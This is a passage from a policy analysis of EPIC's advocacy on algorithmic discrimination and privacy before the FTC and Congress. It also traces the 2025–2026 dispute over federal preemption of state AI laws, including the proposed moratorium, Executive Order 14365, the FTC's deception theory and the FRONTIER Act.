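This is a good argument, though some of the savings may reach tenants through lower fees. It also works better for some findings than for others. If a test shows that dropped cases do not predict missed rent, the company can ignore them with almost no loss of accuracy. If they predict it slightly, and Black applicants have more of them, the company has to choose between a little accuracy and a more equal result. EPIC's rule would force the company to discover the problem, but "impermissible bias" does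 not specify how much inequality is too much.

EPIC also called untested systems deceptive, because a company that uses one implies that it works. In this example, that theory fits the landlord better than the tenant, who may never have known the score existed. The landlord paid for the score believing it was reliable, and the FTC counts businesses as consumers.

### Three objections

Critics' first objection was that decisions this large belong to Congress. Berin Szóka, president of the think tank TechFreedom, said in its *FTC Should Focus on Discrete Privacy Issues Avoid Legislating Major Questions* that the Constitution bars the FTC from "making essentially legislative judgments". American Action Forum's *Commercial Surveillance ANPRM* (2022) contrasted the notice with the agency's traditional case-by-case enforcement, at a time when Congress was considering a privacy law. Justin Brookman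 of Consumer Reports had anticipated this objection in EPIC (2022), saying people had been "waiting decades" for Congress to act.

Congress's delay does not give an agency new powers. EPIC's better argument was that Congress had expressly authorised the FTC to write unfairness rules, though that leaves open how far a single rule can go. In June 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. A rule for nearly every company that handles personal data could well raise such a question. Consumer Reports and EPIC had also counted on judges deferring to expert agencies about what their statutes mean, a practice the Court largely ended in 2024.

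TechFreedom's advice to begin with a narrower subject, such as data security, was therefore sensible even for someone who shared EPIC's aims. Vagueness was also a risk. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required "reasonable" security without defining it. EPIC cited the case to show why companies need a rule, but its own proposals rely on words like "reasonably" and "proportionate".

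A second objection is that the rules would burden useful practices. EPIC was too dismissive of this objection. It wrote that secondary data uses have no benefits that outweigh the harms ("it is clear there are none"), a few pages after conceding that research with personal data often serves the public interest.

EPIC's own evidence on lending also suggests that regulation could help or harm borrowers. EPIC cited a 2019 study by Robert Bartlett and colleagues, which found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more in interest on home purchase loans. For loans made online, the gap was 5.3 basis points. So the algorithms discriminated, but less than lending as a whole. A rule that slowed the introduction of automated lending might leave some borrowers worse off, while one that made lenders find and fix the remaining gap would help them. EPIC's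 testing duty could have either effect, depending on how much the tests cost.

The third objection is that unfairness does not cover discrimination. In March 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice, under a statute with nearly the same three-part test as the FTC Act. Business groups sued, and in September 2023 a federal judge in Texas ruled for them. The judge held that this was a major question on which Congress had not clearly given the bureau authority, and noted that the bureau's statute mentions discrimination and unfairness separately.

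EPIC argued that the existing wording of the FTC's unfairness test was enough to cover discrimination. In its view, losing a job or a home is a substantial injury. FTC chair Lina Khan and commissioner Rebecca Slaughter had argued in an earlier case that people cannot avoid the injury from discrimination because they cannot change their race or sex. And if a company has no business reason for a practice, or could meet its needs in a less discriminatory way, the practice has little benefit to weigh against the injury.

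The Texas ruling does not bind the FTC, and the FTC Act has no separate mention of discrimination to suggest that unfairness excludes it. But the major questions argument is stronger against the FTC, because the FTC covers far more of the economy than the CFPB does.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, shows how the agency could get around the problem. From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint of December 2023, the system produced thousands of false matches, which were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. Staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had acted unfairly by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent this, such as testing the system's accuracy.

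Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If it later uses a similar biometric system, it must test the system, tell customers about it, and shut it down if it cannot control the risks. EPIC wanted similar requirements for every company. But Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's legal theory. The FTC faulted Rite Aid for carelessness and treated racial disparity as part of the harm, so the case supports EPIC's testing rule much more strongly than its anti-discrimination rule.

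### How the rulemaking ended

The FTC did not publish a proposed rule in the 26 months between the close of comments and the change of president. Venable's *Welcome to the New Federal Trade Commission* lists the commercial surveillance rule as "Proposed", but the agency had completed only the first step of the rulemaking.

The new leadership did not want to continue. On 27 January 2026 Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking plans (National Law Review, *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation*, 2026). The agency preferred to bring cases, especially over children's privacy, such as the one Disney settled for $10 million (Coyer, *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*, 2026).

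The FTC was also undoing some earlier cases. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce false product reviews. Proskauer's *FTC Focus Calibrating Biden-Era Issues in 2026’s 1st Half* quoted the agency's finding that the original complaint "failed to satisfy the legal requirements of the FTC Act". By late 2026 the surveillance rulemaking had effectively ended, whether or not the FTC ever formally closes it.

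### The two privacy bills

EPIC also sought rules through Congress, which was considering the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) while the FTC prepared its notice. Caitriona Fitzgerald, EPIC's deputy director, testified in support of the bill on 14 June 2022 before the House subcommittee on consumer protection. The other witnesses included David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC who spoke for an industry coalition. The full committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), appeared as a draft in April 2024.

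Both bills limited companies to the data they needed for a requested service or for a list of permitted purposes. On algorithms and state law they differed:

| | ADPPA, July 2022 | APRA draft, April 2024 | APRA as introduced, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using personal data to discriminate | Forbidden | Forbidden | No provision |
| Impact assessments | Yearly, for large data holders whose algorithms pose a consequential risk of harm | Similar | None |
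| Checks before deployment | Developers evaluate the design and training data of algorithms used in consequential decisions | Similar | None |
| Opting out of automated decisions | None | Yes, for decisions on matters such as housing, jobs and credit | None |
| State privacy laws | Displaced, with exceptions that include Illinois's biometric privacy law | Displaced, but people in Illinois could still claim that law's damages | Similar to the draft |

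EPIC accepted much less in the ADPPA than it asked of the FTC five months later. The bill would have required companies to send their assessments to the FTC but not to publish even a summary, and a bad result would not by itself have stopped them from using the system. The two were much closer on discrimination, where EPIC's proposed FTC rule repeats the bill's ban on making "unavailable the equal enjoyment of goods or services". Borrowing those words was risky, because judges who apply the major questions doctrine sometimes treat Congress's failure to pass a bill as a sign that the agency lacks the power to adopt similar rules.

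EPIC's largest concession was on preemption. It had long favoured floor preemption, in which a federal law displaces only weaker state laws. The ADPPA would instead have displaced most of the general privacy laws in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia. It would have spared state civil rights laws, general consumer protection laws and rules on data breaches, among others, and let California's privacy agency enforce the federal act.

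EPIC judged that the ADPPA's limits on data were strong enough to justify overriding comprehensive state privacy laws. For most Americans they were, since 45 states had no such law. But people in states such as Colorado and Virginia would have lost the right to opt out of some automated profiling. EPIC cited those opt-outs as examples to the FTC that November, and the ADPPA had no equivalent.

The April 2024 draft of the APRA filled that gap, but it would also have explicitly ended the FTC's surveillance rulemaking. EPIC would have had to give up the rule to get the statute. In theory this was a good trade, because a statute would have settled whether the FTC had the authority.

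In June, the bill's sponsors removed the civil rights and algorithm sections. EPIC and civil rights groups objected, and the House committee cancelled its vote on 27 June after Republican leaders also opposed the bill. Neither the ADPPA nor the APRA reached the House floor.

The APRA would have displaced state laws only on matters it covered, so the June cuts, which removed its rules on algorithms, would probably have left states freer to write their own.

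## Federal preemption of state AI laws

By July 2026 more than half the states had enacted some kind of AI law, according to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Since May 2025 the Trump administration and several Republican leaders in Congress have tried to override such laws through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It takes three forms:

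- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces.
- Field preemption: federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves states no room. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the Natural Gas Act had this effect on a Michigan law.
- Conflict preemption: either nobody can obey both laws at once, or the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. In 2011 the Court threw out state claims against makers of generic drugs for failing to change their labels, because federal rules did not let them make the change on their own.

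The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cited both cases in a comment to the FTC. It added that courts usually presume against implied preemption, whether field or conflict, in areas that states have long regulated, such as consumer protection.

### The argument over a single standard

In January 2026, more than 40 business, free-market and conservative groups asked Congress to temporarily block certain state AI laws while it wrote a national framework, with existing general laws still in force. Their letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), argues that companies selling software nationwide have to follow every state's rules and that their customers end up paying the legal costs. It argues that large firms can absorb these costs more easily than start-ups can, and that a few states can end up setting policy for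 the whole country because AI products cross state borders.

The democratic argument for preemption has some force, since a Texan cannot vote in California but may have to use software built to California's rules. But a ban on state AI laws would not give the Texan a say either, because it would also stop Texas from writing its own.

In their argument about cost, the groups did not name two state AI laws that a company cannot obey together. Matt Schruers, whose trade association signed the letter, came closer to identifying such a conflict at a Washington conference on 1 December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that he pointed to online safety laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also worried that states would define AI products differently.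 But states have copied one another, at least in their rules for the most powerful models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described the transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical.

EPIC argues that most state AI laws are narrow. Legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and about 1,400 in the first half of 2026, but EPIC says over 80% were not enacted. Its examples of narrow measures include some that regulate nobody, such as a Florida resolution recognising "CyberBay", around Tampa, as a centre for cybersecurity and AI. That could still leave about 240 measures enacted from the 2025 bills, and companies worry most about a few broad laws such as Colorado's, which EPIC calls a landmark.

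EPIC's better argument is about timing. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, wrote that governments should regulate complex systems by starting small and learning what works, whereas the administration wanted to stop the states before it had outlined a replacement. Neither privacy bill that EPIC worked on reached the House floor, so a "temporary" gap could last a long time. The ban itself might prolong the gap, because companies want a federal standard largely to escape state laws and would have less reason to press Congress for one once those laws were gone.

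### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into a large budget bill. EPIC (2025) joined more than 140 other organisations in opposing it, and Butler called it "a gift to Big Tech". In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal funding, which states would lose if they enforced AI laws. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), the wording was so unclear that it might have put the entire $42.5 billion federal broadband programme at risk.

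On 30 June Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise under which the ban would last five years and spare certain laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bars people from using AI to imitate artists' voices. In a statement the same day, EPIC (2025) argued that the exemption might not save even that law, because a law against AI voice cloning necessarily burdens AI more than other things. A judge might instead have asked whether the burden was proportionate to the harm, but Tennessee would have had to go to court to settle the question.

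Blackburn soon turned against her own amendment, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition to preemption itself was weaker than that margin suggests. Blackburn said she changed her position because Congress had not yet passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, and the following March she released a bill that would override conflicting state AI laws. She objected to displacing state laws without federal rules to replace them, which was also EPIC's main complaint.

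Cruz said in September that his idea was "not at all dead". In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and President Trump backed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill. Republican governors, 36 state attorneys general and about 300 state policymakers had spoken out against preemption by then, and Congress left it out of the bill.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so he told federal agencies to challenge or discourage state laws with whatever powers they had. Butler published his assessment four days later. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, or WLF, took stock of the order the following June:

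| Trump's instruction | Butler's prediction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws | It cannot sue on its own, but may join companies' cases | It joined a suit against Colorado in April 2026 |
| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, and those states lose some broadband money | Probably unlawful without Congress | No list by late June 2026 |
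| The FCC, which regulates communications, considers a national disclosure standard for AI | The FCC has no such power over AI companies | Still waiting for the Commerce list in late June |
| The FTC explains when its ban on deception displaces state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | No such state laws exist, and the FTC Act would not displace them | A proposed statement in July that shows no actual conflict |
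| Advisers draft a federal statute | "Much easier said than done" | Recommendations in March 2026, but no statute |

Butler was too confident about the Justice Department. The department sued Arizona directly over a state immigration law, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down most of the disputed provisions. It had detailed federal immigration statutes to rely on in that case, but Congress has passed nothing comparable on AI. Jung also expected the department to find it harder to bring AI cases alone.

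The first test was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which banned algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing, employment and health care and required baseline testing and disclosure. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Jung reported that three days later the court fully blocked the act.

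Jung counted this as the task force's first win. But Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The court's order therefore probably kept the law on hold without deciding whether it was valid. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

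Butler had predicted how the Justice Department would get involved, but he underestimated how much it could gain without a ruling. It is uncertain how much of Colorado's retreat the lawsuit caused, because critics had attacked the act since 2024 and the state had already amended it.

EPIC had meanwhile taken its objections to the FCC, which was already asking about state AI laws in two proceedings on barriers to building wired and wireless networks. EPIC (2026) argued, first with two other groups and then alone, that Congress had never given the FCC jurisdiction to preempt such laws. An earlier case supports EPIC's argument. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for State AI Regulation* notes that in 2016 an appeals court overturned a federal attempt to override state limits on city-run broadband networks, which are much closer to the FCC's usual work than chatbots are.

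The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The standard would not preempt general consumer protection laws or laws that protect children. EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) objected that these exceptions did not mention state privacy laws or the newer AI laws, and that the framework offered no general privacy protections. Under a statute based on the framework, a state could still prosecute a company for using a chatbot to commit fraud, but might not be able to require the company to test the chatbot first.

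### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its proposed policy statement. Because the FTC Act does not expressly displace state law, the agency had to argue for implied preemption. It reasoned that AI companies lead customers to expect accurate answers, but a state law against algorithmic discrimination may cause a company to give up some accuracy for more equal results. If the company hid the change, the agency argued, it would deceive its customers and violate Section 5, so a state law requiring the deception would conflict with federal law.

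Suppose a tenant-screening company stops counting dropped eviction cases to comply with a state discrimination law, and its scores become slightly less accurate. If it still advertises them to landlords as the most accurate available, the landlords have a fair complaint. But the company could comply with both the state law and the federal ban on deceptive advertising by correcting its ads.

EPIC asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. It argued first that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress and that the FTC "does not have the authority to directly preempt state law". This would be too broad as a general rule about agencies, which can preempt state law if they stay within the powers Congress gave them and follow the required procedure. In 1982, the Supreme Court held that a binding federal regulation on home loans overrode California law just as a statute would.

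The FTC had done neither. A policy statement is guidance, and ICLE expected courts to give it little deference. Even a binding rule might have failed. In 1990 an appeals court struck down an FTC rule that would have overridden state restrictions on optometrists, because the FTC Act did not clearly give the agency power over the states themselves. EPIC was therefore right about this statement, but it should be careful with the broader claim, because the privacy rule it wanted from the FTC in 2022 could also have displaced conflicting state laws.

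EPIC then argued that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, so obeying a state AI law cannot be deceptive. This does not quite answer the FTC, because a landlord may assume that the screening company follows state law without knowing that doing so changes the score. EPIC also cited a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. That support does not show that people think companies already do this.

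The stronger reply is that no state law stops companies from disclosing what they have done. Kevin Moriarty, who advised Lina Khan when she chaired the FTC, pointed out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that a company could have satisfied both Section 5 and Colorado's original law by making that disclosure. ICLE likewise knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey Section 5 as well. It suggested that the FTC might only mean that following a state law is no defence for a company that also deceives its customers. That position would be correct and would not displace any state law.

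EPIC's last argument was that algorithmic discrimination is itself unfair under Section 5, so the FTC would be pushing companies to break the statute it enforces. EPIC relied on the Rite Aid case and on a 2022 complaint alleging that a car dealer had charged Black and Latino customers more. The doubts about whether unfairness covers discrimination apply here too, but EPIC did not need the argument. States can forbid discrimination whether or not Section 5 does, and the FTC took no position on unfairness in the statement.

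ICLE's criticism of the preemption theory carries particular weight because ICLE supports uniform federal AI policy and thinks heavy state regulation harms consumers. It asked the FTC to revise the statement, not to withdraw it. ICLE is also a risky ally for EPIC because it regards a company's choice of training data, and its chatbot's answers, as speech that the First Amendment protects. Companies could use the same argument against state AI laws. As of late November 2026, the FTC's statement was still a proposal.

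### From a ban to a floor

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a different approach in June 2026 with a draft that combined preemption with federal duties for AI companies. The draft, which Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still enforce laws of general application and rules on what happens after deployment.

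Development here means what a company does before release, such as training a model, adjusting it and testing its safety. Deployment means offering or using the finished system. Separating them makes sense because a developer usually trains one model for all fifty states, while a landlord who buys a tenant score uses it in a particular place. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which the sponsors wrote that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines".

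Development and deployment are hard to separate when a state regulates what a model may produce. A law forbidding chatbots from having sexual conversations with children, for example, appears to regulate deployment, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state is regulating development. More than 100 organisations raised this problem in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), adding that an attorney general with a small budget might give up before a court decided the point. Colorado's retreat that spring made the worry credible. AI Now, which wrote the Zero Trust framework with EPIC, signed the letter, but EPIC is not among the listed signatories.

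The groups went too far in writing that training is the only way to stop a model from doing something dangerous. A company can also filter the model's answers, check users' ages or withhold a product. A law that made landlords tell rejected applicants about a score would require no retraining. But Bullock, a legal researcher who wanted to fix the draft, also expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. He thought the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's replacement law and a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Chatbot safety laws for children might or might not survive.

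Bullock still thought Congress should amend the draft instead of rejecting it, because states cannot do some of this work well. Illinois requires audits of powerful AI systems but sets only vague standards, and the companies pay their own auditors, who may compete to be lenient. The draft would let a federal agency license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. xAI can satisfy California's transparency law with a very general safety framework, whereas the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

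Bullock also warned that without a statute the executive branch would improvise. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block new state laws during three years of rapid change. He proposed preempting only state rules that had a federal equivalent.

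That exchange would suit Bullock better than EPIC, because his main concern is catastrophic risk, which the new federal duties address. EPIC cares more about discrimination and privacy, and on those issues it could have lost state laws and gained little. Narrowing the preemption therefore mattered even more for EPIC's purposes.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which was referred to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It came much closer to Bullock's proposal. States could not place "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. They could keep general laws, protections for children and rules for businesses that deploy AI. On its face, the bill would leave most state laws on discriminatory hiring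 or tenant screening in place, though a court that read "developer" broadly could hold that some of them are preempted.

The narrower ban still drew criticism. At the December conference, according to Keith, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected that a three-year preemption provision in the bill could keep states from responding to new risks. He called three years "a lifetime in AI". ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* faulted the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

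On 19 November Trahan went further and used a new summary of the bill to call for floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. EPIC has traditionally held this position, although it accepted weaker protection for state laws in the 2022 privacy bill.

EPIC appears not to have published a position on either AI bill. Butler came closest to one at the December conference. Keith reported Butler's view that Congress should identify the strongest protections states have passed and match them in federal law, leaving ordinary conflict preemption to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law.

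Trahan's version could protect states better. Under ordinary conflict preemption, a company could argue that Congress had struck a careful balance and that a stricter state law was an obstacle to it. A clause that expressly preserves stricter laws would rule out most of that argument.

A floor would not give Schruers the single national standard he wants, because companies would still have to follow any stricter state laws. It can also be hard to tell which law is more protective. For example, the federal law might give a company three days to report a serious incident, while a state law allows only one day but covers fewer kinds of incident. The one-day deadline would probably survive if courts compared the laws provision by provision, but it might not if they compared them as a whole.
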